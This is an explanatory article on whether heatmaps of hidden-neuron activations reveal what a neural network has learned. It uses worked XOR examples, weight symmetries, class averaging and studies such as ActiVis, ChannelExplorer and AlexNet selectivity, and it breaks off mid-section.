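# Whether plots of hidden-neuron activations reveal what a neural network has learned

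## What does a plot of hidden activations show, and how do people read it?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. A training procedure, not an engineer, adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. The trained network may sort images or sentences very well, but the numbers inside it are not labelled with what they represent. One common way to study them is to feed the network some inputs, record what the neurons between input and output produce, and plot the results as a heatmap, a grid in which colour shows the size of each number. Each row is a neuron and each column is an input or a class of inputs. A reader looks along a row, sees where it is dark, and concludes that this neuron "detects" vertical strokes, say,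 or sharks. How much trust such a reading deserves depends on what exactly the colours record and how much the reader concludes from them.

### Neurons, layers and activations

A neuron does a small calculation. It multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight (the strength of that connection, which may be negative), adds up the products, and adds one more number of its own, the bias. In the notation of Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, the result for neuron *j* is

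*z*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ + Σₖ *w*ⱼₖ *a*ₖ

where *a*ₖ is the number arriving from neuron *k* of the layer before, *w*ⱼₖ is the weight on that connection and *b*ⱼ is the bias. The neuron then puts *z* through a fixed function, and what comes out is its **activation**: the number the neuron outputs for one given input. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, *z*). It leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron with weights 1 and −1 and no bias. If 0.8 and 0.3 arrive, its activation is 0.5; if the two numbers change places, *z* is −0.5 and the activation is 0. Another choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

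Neurons sit in layers. The input layer holds the raw data, the output layer gives the answer (often one score per class), and any layer between them is a hidden layer. The activations of a hidden layer together form a new description of the input. *Breaking Through*, a teaching chapter on multi-layer networks, explains that the hidden neurons give the data new coordinates, in which previously inseparable classes become separable. People look at hidden layers because, if the network has found a useful way to describe its inputs, that description should be in the hidden activations.

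### Two kinds of plot

A **per-input plot** has one column for each input. The cell in row *j* and column *i* shows only the activation of neuron *j* for input *i*. These plots get large quickly. A layer of a thousand neurons and a test set of ten thousand images produce ten million cells.

A **class-average plot** has one column per class. Its cell for neuron *j* and class *c* is

*m*ⱼ꜀ = (1/*n*꜀) Σ *a*ⱼ(*x*), summed over all inputs *x* of class *c*

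that is, the sum of the neuron's activations over the inputs of the class, divided by their number *n*꜀. If a class has three inputs and the neuron's activations for them are 0, 1 and 5, the cell holds 2. Ten thousand columns shrink to ten, at the price that a cell no longer belongs to any one input.

In both kinds of plot, the maker's choices can change the picture without changing the network. One choice is the colour scale, and especially whether to normalise each neuron's row separately. Suppose one neuron's activations run from 0 to 10 and another's from 0 to 0.1. On a scale shared by the whole layer, the second row looks blank. If the maker scales each row to its own range, the two rows look equally vivid, and the reader cannot see the hundredfold difference between them. Another choice is the order of the rows. The neurons of an ordinary layer have no natural order, so the maker may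 sort them by their response to one class. Sorting gathers the dark cells into a block, while the same numbers in their original order may look like scattered dots. None of these choices is wrong, but a reader who does not know them cannot tell how much of the pattern they produced.

These plots often appear beside saliency maps, a different kind of heatmap that colours the *input image* to mark the regions that counted towards a decision. Manning's *Interpreting what convnets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes the best-known method, Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the last layer of an image network that still keeps track of positions in the picture, and calculates how strongly the score of the chosen class would change with each of that layer's channels (a channel is one neuron's output at every position). It then weights the channels accordingly, adds them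 up, and lays the sum over the photograph. For a picture of African elephants, the result highlights, among other things, the shape of the ears. The map shows where in the image the evidence lay, but it has no row for any single neuron because the method sums over all of them. The same chapter contains a warning against over-interpreting single channels, which applies to activation plots too.

### Three claims a reader may make

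People who study an activation plot tend to conclude that "the network has learned X", which can mean at least three things.

It may be an **information claim**, meaning that the layer contains information about the class, so someone who saw only its activations could guess the class better than chance. The claim is about the layer as a whole and can be true regardless of which neurons carry the information or whether the rest of the network uses it.

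People may read the plot as evidence for a **feature claim**, the claim that a particular neuron stands for a particular feature. This is true only if the neuron's activation is high when the feature is present and low when it is absent, including on inputs not shown in the plot.

A reader may instead make a **mechanism claim**, which describes the steps by which the network gets from input to output. For example, the reader might claim that the network first finds a left vertical bar and two horizontal bars and then combines them into an F.

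Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. A layer can contain full information about the class even if no single neuron represents anything a person could name. A neuron can also track a feature closely but have outgoing weights near zero, so that the output hardly depends on it. Yet people describing a plot can easily move from one claim to another without noting the difference. Rauber and colleagues, for example, coloured a scatterplot of house-number images by the activation of one neuron, number 460, and wrote that the neuron "is responsible for finding" one of two clusters of images. The colours show that the neuron's activation is high for images in that cluster, but a scatterplot cannot show whether the network would fail to tell the two clusters apart without that neuron.

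### Six neurons and the alphabet

A small study shows the practice from start to finish. In *Letters of the Alphabet*, Beyenne (2022) trained a network to name the 26 letters of the English alphabet. Each letter was drawn on a nine-by-nine grid of filled and empty squares, which gave the network an input of 81 ones and zeros. The network had a single hidden layer of six sigmoid neurons and 26 outputs. Beyenne had first tried ten and eight hidden neurons, and reports that training reduced the total squared error to 0.01.

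For each node, Beyenne drew a nine-by-nine heatmap, with red where a filled square raises the chance of an activation and yellow where it lowers it. The cells represent squares of the drawing, so these are not strictly per-input or class-average plots. But Beyenne reads them in the same way, and ends with a table that assigns letters and strokes to every node. A slightly shortened version of the table follows.

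| Node | Letters that activate it | Strokes that Beyenne assigns to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, F, E, R, B, I, U, T | left vertical bar; top and middle horizontal bars; upper half of the right vertical bar |
| 2 | O, P, E, F, D, B, G, L, C, S, Z, I, Q, R, Y | left and right vertical bars; top, bottom and, weakly, middle horizontal bars |
| 3 | P, R | left vertical bar; top and middle horizontal bars; upper half of the right vertical bar |
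| 4 | C, D, G, O, I, Q, U | left and, weakly, right vertical bars; top and bottom horizontal bars |
| 5 | every letter but I, T, X and Y | left and right vertical bars; top, middle and bottom horizontal bars; a faint diagonal |
| 6 | T, V, W, X, M, N, Z | top corners; bottom middle square; left and right vertical bars |

The table is partly plausible as an explanation, since round letters gather at node 4 and slanted ones at node 6. But its two right-hand columns don't match well. It lists almost the same strokes for nodes 1 and 3, yet node 1 responds to eight letters and node 3 to two. The letter B, as usually drawn, has every stroke listed for node 3 but is missing from that node's row.

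A second difficulty is that the table lists different letters under the same set of nodes. A, H, J and K appear only at node 5; M, N, V and W share nodes 5 and 6; and C, D, G, O and Q share nodes 2, 4 and 5. In total, the table contains only 12 different patterns for 26 letters. If the error of 0.01 covers the whole alphabet, the network does tell these letters apart, and it must do so by how strongly each node responds, because its outputs depend only on the six hidden activations. The table doesn't record those strengths. The study therefore gives fair support to an information claim about the layer, much weaker support to feature claims about the nodes, and hardly any to a mechanism claim.

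Beyenne's stated aim was that by the end of the experiments "neural networks will become transparent", but the study contains no test that could show this. Beyenne reports no ablation (silencing a node to see which letters the network then gets wrong), no second training run from other starting weights, and no heatmaps of an untrained network for comparison. Beyenne also did not show the network a lone vertical bar to see whether node 1 would respond. In a follow-up experiment, Beyenne grouped the letters by shape and compared heatmaps with and without ten per cent noise in the input. Nodes 1 and 6 "seem to have flipped" for the group of A and H, Beyenne noted, but did not try to find out why.

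### From single pictures to tools

Larger networks have far too many neurons for a hand-made table, so designers have built software to plot their activations. Kahng, Andrews and colleagues (2017) developed an early industrial example, *ACTIVIS*, with more than 15 engineers, researchers and data scientists at Facebook, and installed it on the company's machine-learning platform. Its central view is a matrix with neurons as columns and inputs as rows (the other way round from the plots defined above), in which darker cells mark stronger activations. A row can be a single input, a whole class, or any group the user defines, such as all questions containing the word "where". For a group, each cell shows the neuron's mean activation, so one matrix can combine rows from a per-input plot and a class-average plot. The user can also sort the neurons by their response to a chosen class.

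One researcher at Facebook asked the designers for more detail on each neuron than its average activation, and the team's first answer was to add the variance and the distribution. Other researchers cautioned that these summaries could also mislead, because they might miss patterns that run across many neurons. The team then added a scatterplot in which each dot is an input and inputs with similar activations lie close together. In the paper's opening scenario, an imaginary user named Susan has trained a network to sort questions into six types. The class rows of the matrix look quite distinct to her, which may suggest that the network classifies well, but the questions of different types are not clearly separated in the scatterplot.

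Kahng and colleagues say that ActiVis helps people understand how a model derives its predictions, and that comparing activation patterns can reveal the causes of misclassification. Both are claims about the model's mechanism, or close to it. The evidence comes from one-hour sessions in which three Facebook employees explored their own text classifiers and thought aloud. One of them, a data scientist, noticed that some neurons were not active at all and that some texts with very different content produced surprisingly similar patterns. She decided to change the training settings, guessing that this would improve the model, but the paper does not report what happened. The sessions are good evidence that people find things in such plots that they want to follow up, but they do not establish whether those things caused the model's behavior.

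*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025), a preprint revised in 2026, introduces a recent successor for image networks, a program of the same name. Each neuron, or channel, in such a network is applied at many positions in the picture, so its output is a grid of numbers. The program condenses each grid into one number and draws a per-input plot of these summaries, a heatmap with a row for each channel and a column for each image, grouped by class. If a row is dark for all the sharks and pale elsewhere, the designers read the resulting stripe as a sign that the channel detects features identifying that class.

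Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues are unusually open about the choices behind their picture. The program picks one image from each cluster of similar activation patterns within a class, rather than a random sample. It uses absolute values, so a strongly negative number looks the same as a strongly positive one. By default it also takes the numbers *before* the ReLU, which would turn the negative ones into zero; the designers compared both versions and saw no qualitative difference in the patterns. They chose the remaining defaults by trying several ways of condensing a channel and several ways of ordering the rows, and keeping the ones that gave the most stripes. Choosing defaults this way makes the picture easier to read, but it also partly determines the number of stripes, so that number cannot serve as independent evidence that the network has organised itself by class.

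The designers also used the heatmap to prune InceptionV3, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes. In the last block of image layers, they removed channels whose rows showed no class pattern. (They write that they removed channels "in descending order of importance", presumably a slip for ascending.) With up to 74% of the channels removed, the network scored 0.498 on 50,000 test images, against 0.500 when intact. This shows that the network can do without those channels, but it is weaker evidence about the stripes, because two standard pruning methods that use the size of the weights and no heatmap scored about as well (0.501) after removing 40% of the weights in a layer of VGG16, another image network.

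Nine graduate students also tried the tool, four of whom were working with deep learning. Asked to find misleading channels in the heatmap, all nine chose rows from its lower half, and removing those channels left the network's performance unchanged. But by default the program sorts the rows by how well they separate the classes, with the worst at the bottom, so the students may have relied on the row order as much as on the activations.

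Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues became more careful in their claims between the preprint and the revised version. In the preprint, they said the channel display would highlight the channels' "performance impacts and generalizability"; in the revised version, they say it highlights the channels' ability to separate classes and detect features. They now also say that the tool points to regions of interest and does not deliver definitive diagnoses. In both versions, they claim that it makes the model's decision-making more transparent. The paper therefore contains all three kinds of claim: that a layer separates the classes, that a channel may encode dogs' eyes, and that the user can see how the model decides.

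### Two small networks for comparison

Readings of activation plots are hard to check for networks of realistic size, because nobody knows the true mechanism. A small network that computes exclusive-or (XOR) is a useful example because everything about it is known. The XOR of two binary inputs is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. *The XOR Problem*, another teaching chapter, describes it as the simplest Boolean function (a rule from zeros and ones to a zero or a one) that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute. Two hidden neurons are enough to compute it, and there is more than one way to set their weights.

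The **sum network** adds the inputs:

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)
- output = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Kang's *L2 deep feedforward networks* presents the example as a worked solution for students, and Ma's *XOR Problem & ReLU Networks* (2025) traces it to the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow and colleagues.

The **difference network** subtracts them:

- *g*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
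- *g*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)
- output = *g*₁ + *g*₂

Here *g*₁ is active only when the first input is on and the second is off, and *g*₂ only when the second is on and the first is off. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* builds exclusive-or from the same two cases, but instead of ReLUs it uses neurons that output a sign.

Laid out like a per-input plot, with numbers where the colours would be, the two networks look like this:

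| | Input (0, 0) | Input (0, 1) | Input (1, 0) | Input (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum network:** *h*₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Difference network:** *g*₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *g*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the input (1, 1), shown in the last column, the sum network has *h*₁ = 2 and *h*₂ = 2 − 1 = 1, so its output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. In the difference network, both subtractions give 0, so neither hidden neuron is active and the output is also 0.

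## Can the plot change while the network's behaviour stays the same?

The sum network and the difference network give the same answers on the task's four inputs, but their plots look very different. Both designs turn up in training. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on a version of XOR with inputs of −1 and 1 (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*). Of the 296 that reached a near-zero error, 34 had the sum network's design and 83 had the difference network's. However, the two networks differ on some other inputs. On (0.5, 0.5), for example, the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0, so one could argue that their plots should differ because they compute different functions.

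A **function-preserving change** alters a network's weights but leaves its output the same for every input. If the plot of hidden-neuron activations also changes, a change in the network's behaviour cannot be the cause.

### Five changes to the sum network

The most harmless change is to reorder the neurons. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ swap places along with their weights, the two rows of the plot swap and the output stays the same. A layer of *n* neurons has *n*! possible orders, so the six nodes of Beyenne's alphabet network have 720. This works with any activation function, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out. Reordering misleads only a reader who attaches meaning to a row's position.

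Scaling a neuron's weights can change the plot more. For any positive number *α*, ReLU(*αz*) = *α* ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *α* and dividing its outgoing weights by *α* leaves the network's output unchanged. With *α* = 10, *h*₁ in the sum network becomes ReLU(10*x*₁ + 10*x*₂), and its row changes from 0, 1, 1, 2 to 0, 10, 10, 20. Its outgoing weight falls from 1 to 0.1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 0.1·20 − 2·1 = 0, as before.

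On a colour scale shared by both rows, *h*₂ is now barely visible, because its largest value is now a twentieth of *h*₁'s, down from half. Scaling *h*₂ instead would make *h*₂ the brighter row. A reader who assumes that brighter neurons are more important could therefore pick either neuron, even though the function is the same. The *α* for each neuron can be chosen independently. Plotting class averages has the same problem, since scaling a row scales its mean by the same factor. Normalising each row removes the effect of the scaling, but it also hides real differences in size.

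This rescaling depends on the ReLU. A sigmoid neuron cannot output more than 1 whatever its weights are, so its row can't be rescaled freely. A tanh neuron, whose output runs from −1 to 1, allows a different change. If we flip the signs of its bias and of all the weights into and out of it, every colour in its row turns into its opposite, but the network behaves the same.

We can also copy *h*₁ with all its incoming weights and give the original and the copy an outgoing weight of 0.5 each. The output stays the same, but the plot now has two rows with the values 0, 1, 1, 2. Anyone who counts rows will find that two thirds of the layer responds to "at least one input on", compared with half in the original network.

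Adding a neuron with an outgoing weight of zero also changes the plot without changing the network's output, whatever the neuron's incoming weights are. If we add *g*₁ from the difference network to the sum network in this way, the plot gains a row that is active only for (1, 0). The neuron looks like a perfect detector for that input but has no effect on the answer. Checking for outgoing weights of zero would reveal this neuron, but not every neuron that could be removed without changing the output. Theiss and colleagues also list groups of neurons whose contributions cancel, such as two copies of *g*₁ with outgoing weights of 1 and −1.

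The last change, unlike the earlier ones, keeps the plot the same but alters the network's behaviour outside the data. It involves input directions that the data never use. Suppose the sum network has a third input that is 0 in all the data, connected to *h*₁ with a weight of 100. The plot and the outputs on the data stay the same, since 100 times 0 is 0, but if the third input rises to 0.1, *h*₁ and the output both rise by 10. Image sets contain such inputs, such as a corner pixel that is black in every picture. They also contain unused combinations of inputs. If two pixels are always equal, for example, weights of 5 and −5 on them cancel.

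| Version of the sum network | Rows of the plot for (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | How it computes the output 0, 1, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *h*₁: 0, 1, 1, 2<br>*h*₂: 0, 0, 0, 1 | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
| Neurons in the other order | *h*₂: 0, 0, 0, 1<br>*h*₁: 0, 1, 1, 2 | −2*h*₂ + *h*₁ |
| *h*₁ times ten | *h*₁: 0, 10, 10, 20<br>*h*₂: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1*h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |
| *h*₁ and a copy | *h*₁: 0, 1, 1, 2<br>copy: 0, 1, 1, 2<br>*h*₂: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5*h*₁ + 0.5·copy − 2*h*₂ |
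| Idle neuron *g*₁ added | *h*₁: 0, 1, 1, 2<br>*h*₂: 0, 0, 0, 1<br>*g*₁: 0, 0, 1, 0 | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ + 0·*g*₁ |
| Weight of 100 on an unused input | *h*₁: 0, 1, 1, 2<br>*h*₂: 0, 0, 0, 1 | *h*₁ − 2*h*₂ |

### What such changes cannot remove

Theiss and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer and proved that the exact changes in their catalogue, in any combination, can only add, duplicate or scale rows of a plot, or undo one of these operations. A ReLU neuron has a kink where *z* = 0, which is where it switches on. In the sum network, the kinks lie where *x*₁ + *x*₂ equals 0 and where it equals 1. If a kink is visible in the function itself, every equivalent network in the catalogue must contain at least one neuron with its kink in that place, which makes some rows harder to remove than others.

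However, *h*₂ can be replaced with a neuron that responds in the opposite direction. If the replacement, *r*, computes ReLU(1 − *x*₁ − *x*₂), an added third neuron, *t*, computes ReLU(−*x*₁ − *x*₂), and the output is 2 − *h*₁ − 2*r* + 2*t*, the network still computes the same function for every input, including negative and fractional ones. But *h*₂'s row was 0, 0, 0, 1, while *r*'s is 1, 0, 0, 0 and *t*'s is all zeros. A neuron labelled "detects that both inputs are on" has been replaced by one that would be labelled "detects that both are off".

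How much a network's weights can change without altering its behaviour depends on its spare neurons. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), the neurons of every ReLU network can be reordered and rescaled in this way, and some networks allow further changes. When a network allows no further changes, its weights can often be worked out from its inputs and outputs, up to order and scale. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) adds that a sizeable region of possible weight settings allows only reordering and rescaling, and describes four ways in which other settings come to allow more. If a network allows only these two changes, any network of the same shape that behaves identically will produce the same plot, apart from the order of the rows and the brightness of each.

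Large networks usually have more neurons than they need, and the freedom to change the plot without changing the function grows quickly with the extra neurons. Theiss and colleagues measured this freedom through the similarities between inputs. The similarity of two inputs is the inner product of their columns in the plot, found by multiplying each neuron's two activations and adding up the products. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have identical columns and a similarity of 1 in the sum network, but a similarity of 0 in the difference network. Theiss and colleagues proved that the range of similarity patterns a single function can have widens with every added neuron up to a limit, which is the same for every function. If the input vectors are independent enough, which is typical when there are no more images than pixels, a change that leaves the function exactly the same can bring the pattern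 arbitrarily close to a perfect correlation, or a perfect anti-correlation, with any chosen pattern. By their formula, 4,949 extra neurons are enough for a hundred images.

### Rotating a linear layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, had earlier worked out all the ways the hidden activations can change without changing the output in a simpler kind of network, one with no activation function. Its hidden activations are *W*₁*x* and its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two tables of weights. Let *Q* be any invertible matrix, which means any reversible way of mixing the hidden neurons. If *W*₁ is replaced by *QW*₁ and *W*₂ by *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, the output stays the same for every input because *Q*⁻¹*Q* cancels, but each row of the plot becomes a mixture of the old rows.

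Suppose a linear layer has two neurons. The first gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and the second gives 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. Let *Q* replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. The first neuron now gives 0.71 for both animals, and the second gives 0.71 for a cat and −0.71 for a dog. Neither neuron responds only to cats any more, but the network tells cats from dogs just as well as before. The similarity between cat and dog is still 0, because this *Q* is a rotation combined with a mirror flip, which preserves lengths and angles. Other choices of *Q* can change the similarity. If *Q* instead replaces the first original neuron with the sum of the two and leaves the second alone, the activations are (1, 0) for a cat and (1, 1) for a dog, and their similarity rises from 0 to 1.

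Whether a trained linear network has this second, larger freedom depends on what it minimises besides training error. Braun and colleagues distinguish four cases, shown in the table, where "size" means the sum of squares.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarities between inputs |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | size of the product *W*₂*W*₁ | almost free |
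| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden activations plus size of *W*₂ | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | fixed by the training data |

The cases split because the product *W*₂*W*₁ is the same for every *Q*, so only a condition on the separate layers can distinguish one *Q* from another. If *Q* stretches the hidden activations, their size increases and the total is no longer minimal. Rotations don't stretch the activations, so they are still allowed in the two strict cases. In those cases, the training data fix the similarities, but the rows of the plot can still be rotated.

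Braun and colleagues illustrated this with a network that learns where 16 items belong in a tree of categories. With 16 hidden neurons, the per-input plot is a 16-by-16 grid, and they found an error-free solution of the free kind whose activations form a picture of an elephant. The similarities between its activations for different items are highly ordered but unrelated to the tree. In the strict solutions, the plot looks arbitrary and unstructured, yet the similarities reflect the tree (mixed with the statistics of the inputs for the minimum weight-norm type). This is arguably more troubling for a reader of heatmaps, who might be suspicious of an elephant but would probably dismiss the other two plots as noise, even though they belong to the solutions organised around the task.

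Braun and colleagues also let a linear network drift at random among its error-free solutions. At the start, they fitted a linear decoder, a second model that predicts the targets from the hidden activations. Its predictions soon became wrong, although the network still solved the task. The hidden layer contained the information about the targets throughout, but the decoder's original rule for reading it no longer worked.

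### Two elephants in a digit classifier

Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, starting from small random weights. They plotted the hidden neurons' activations for 1,024 training images, grouped by digit, and the columns for images of the same digit resembled one another. They then used constrained optimisation to adjust the weights so that the plot, which has about a million cells, looked like a picture of two elephants, while the network's predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set.

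This demonstration is striking, but it does not preserve the network's function. The constraint covered only the predicted labels of training images, and a predicted label is just the digit with the highest score. If the score for "3" falls from 5.0 to 2.1 and the score for "8" rises from 1.0 to 2.0, the label is still "3", though the network's confidence in it is much lower. The two elephants are therefore evidence that a plot can look like almost anything while the network's *decisions* on training images stay the same.

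A separate experiment in the same paper used only exact changes of the kind applied above to the sum network. These changes preserve every score, but they were enough to make the similarities between the digit images unrelated to the task. The experiment produced no picture, but it is the better evidence on whether the function determines the plot.

An exact change could in principle draw a picture as well, if the plot has few enough columns. Suppose that no image in it is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at most as many images as pixels. Then a new neuron can have any row of positive numbers one likes, because one can solve for the incoming weights that produce it. Give a set of such neurons outgoing weights of zero, shrink the activations of the old neurons a thousandfold, and enlarge their outgoing weights to match. On a shared colour scale, the plot would show the picture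 and almost nothing else, with every output intact. (The recipe would not cover the plot by Braun and colleagues, which has more images than the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.)

### Why ordinary training tends to give more honest plots

A defender of activation plots can accept that activations can change while behaviour stays the same, and reasonably reply that ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary patterns. Elephants appear in a network's activations only when someone puts them there. Before Braun and colleagues reshaped the digit network, ordinary training from small weights had given it activations organised by class, and in practice people plot networks as training leaves them.

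A training process that favours small weights will settle the scale *α*, which can vary without changing the function. In the sum network, *h*₁ has two incoming weights of *α* and an outgoing weight of 1/*α*, so the sum of their squares is 2*α*² + 1/*α*². This is 3 at *α* = 1 and 200.01 at *α* = 10, and its minimum is 2.83, at *α* ≈ 0.84. Such training will also remove idle neurons, whose incoming weights add to the total without affecting the output. Theiss and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights gives a single pattern of similarities for a given function, however many neurons the layer has. In that pattern, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The conditions hold for all six types of XOR solution that their training runs produced. The number of rows can still vary, because a neuron can be split into two weaker copies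 without increasing the sum of squares.

Noise in the weights has the same effect. Adding 0.1 to the outgoing weight of *h*₁ in the original sum network raises the output for (1, 1) from 0 to 0.2. In the version with *h*₁ multiplied by ten, the same change raises it from 0 to 2. Scaling *h*₁ down instead makes the output more sensitive to noise in the incoming weights. Braun and colleagues proved that, for linear networks, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights are exactly the minimum representation-norm ones, whose similarities depend only on the training data. They then applied the exact changes to digit classifiers trained from eight random starts. Under noise in the weights, the scaled networks and those with idle neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals. Networks with duplicate neurons held up better, because noise in the copies partly averages out. Unused input directions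 did no harm in this test, but they made the networks sensitive to noise in the images.

A well-trained network does not necessarily have an informative plot. Without noise, none of the exact changes raised the error on test images, so a good test score doesn't show that the hidden layer is of the well-behaved kind. Braun and colleagues proved the same for linear networks, where neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noisy *inputs* ties the similarities to the task. Starting from small weights is also a choice, and readers of someone else's plot may not know whether its maker did so. Braun and colleagues treat the preference for such solutions as a bias of some training methods, and warn against assuming it without a specific justification. The defender's answer seems right, but it makes the plot's value depend on how the network was trained, which the plot does not show.

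### What ReLU gives back to the single neuron

A ReLU layer can't be freely rotated without changing the network's behaviour. Free rotation would otherwise be the most serious problem for anyone who reads plots row by row, since it can remove every "cat neuron" in a layer. It fails here because *Q* mixes the numbers *before* the ReLU, and the next layer has to undo the mixing *after* the ReLU has set the negative ones to zero. Take the sum-and-difference mixing from the cat and dog example, and two inputs whose numbers before the ReLU are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The mixing turns them into (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0), and the ReLU then makes both (0.71, 0). Two inputs that had different activations now have the same ones, so no choice of outgoing weights can make the next layer respond to them differently.

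Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which mixings applied before each activation function can be reversed by an operation after it, for every input. Without an activation function, all invertible mixings can be reversed. With a sigmoid, only reorderings can, and with a ReLU, only reorderings combined with positive scaling. They also proved that the directions of the individual neurons are the only ones that these permitted changes shuffle among themselves, up to sign and length. One can therefore recover the neurons from the list of permitted changes, which would be impossible in a linear layer.

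They tested the difference on a small image network by changing one layer, freezing everything up to that point, and training the later layers for 50 more rounds. Accuracy fell much less when the change was a random reordering with scaling than when it was a random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that randomly rotating the early layers of a network of the same type raised the error about as much as leaving those layers untrained.

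Researchers say that a layer has a **privileged basis** if its activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the directions of single neurons special in a way that mixtures of neurons are not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that such a function makes features more likely to line up with neurons. A layer without a privileged basis, such as a word embedding (the list of numbers by which a language model represents a word), can store a feature in any direction, so there is no reason to expect a single row of its plot to mean anything. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) makes the same argument but also allows for the opposite outcome, in which activations lie away from the neuron directions.

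The argument makes it reasonable to ask what a single ReLU neuron responds to, but it doesn't guarantee an answer. *Toy Models of Superposition* itself warns that features often don't line up with neurons. The argument also doesn't imply that two training runs will produce the same neurons. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) found that neurons of separately trained networks correspond better than chance, while *On Privileged and Convergent Bases* found less agreement between trained networks than between random ones in most cases.

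Some direct evidence suggests that the activation function affects whether people can interpret individual neurons. Earlier researchers had found that single neurons match human concepts more often than random mixtures of neurons do. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the comparison on three image networks: the usual ResNet-50, a version without the ReLU at the end of each block, and ConvNeXt, which has no activation function at that point. Rotating the layer's activations reduced the number of interpretable units in the usual ResNet-50 but not in the other two networks. For layers without that activation function, a heatmap with one row per neuron is only one of infinitely many ways to display the same activations, and there is no reason to expect its rows to be more meaningful than those of any other.

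## What is lost when activations are averaged over a class?

Even in a ReLU layer, where it makes sense to ask what a single neuron responds to, a class-average plot can suggest the wrong answer. In the XOR task, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) form class 0, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) form class 1. If all four are equally common, each cell of the class-average plot is the mean of two activations:

| | Class 0 | Class 1 |
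|---|---|---|
| **Sum network:** *h*₁ | 1 | 1 |
| *h*₂ | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Difference network:** *g*₁ | 0 | 0.5 |
| *g*₂ | 0 | 0.5 |

In the sum network, the activation of *h*₁ for a single input is enough to identify the class, because it is 0 or 2 in class 0 and always 1 in class 1. Averaging makes *h*₁ look uninformative because its mean is 1 in both classes. The other neuron, *h*₂, is active only for the input (1, 1). Its averages make it look like a detector for class 0, although it gives 0 for (0, 0), which is half of that class. Because *h*₂ also gives 0 for (0, 1), the difference in the network's output between (0, 0) and (0, 1) comes entirely from *h*₁.

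The averages also depend on how often each input occurs, even when the weights stay the same. If (0, 0) is three times as common as (1, 1), the class 0 mean of *h*₁ falls to 0.5, and the neuron looks like a detector for class 1. If (1, 1) is three times as common as (0, 0), the mean rises to 1.5, and the neuron looks like a detector for class 0.

Averaging each neuron separately also removes the information about which neurons were active together. The rows of the difference network are identical, although *g*₁ and *g*₂ are never active for the same input. The averages would not change if both neurons gave 1 for (0, 1) and 0 for (1, 0), but the outputs for these inputs would then be 2 and 0, and the network would fail at its task.

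A weak response to every member of a class can have the same mean as a strong response to a few. A mean of 2 over 1,000 images may come from 1,000 activations of 2, or from 20 activations of 100 and 980 zeros. A neuron's variance can be split into the variance between class means and the variance within classes. A class-average plot shows only the first, so the second measures how much the plot hides. All of the variance of *h*₁ is within classes, as is two thirds of the variance of *h*₂.

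### The butterfly neuron in AlexNet

Real networks have neurons like *h*₂. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, studied AlexNet, an image classifier. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of some 5,200 neurons in its last three hidden layers.

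One study compared several ways of scoring how selectively a neuron responds to a class. The strictest, localist selectivity, requires every image of the class to activate the neuron more strongly than any image from outside the class, and no neuron met it. A graded version, recall with perfect precision, is the share of the class's images that activate the neuron more strongly than every image from outside the class. The highest score on this measure in the network was 0.08.

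Two measures from earlier studies gave much higher scores. Precision is the share of a neuron's 60 most strongly activating images that belong to one class. Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS) compares the neuron's mean activation for its preferred class with its mean for all other images. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons examined scored above 0.9 on CCMAS, but only 14 on precision.

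Gale and colleagues also used maximum informedness, the highest informedness a neuron reaches as a detector of any class at any activation threshold. Informedness is the share of the class's images that activate the neuron above the threshold, plus the share of other images that leave it below, minus 1, so a perfect detector scores 1.

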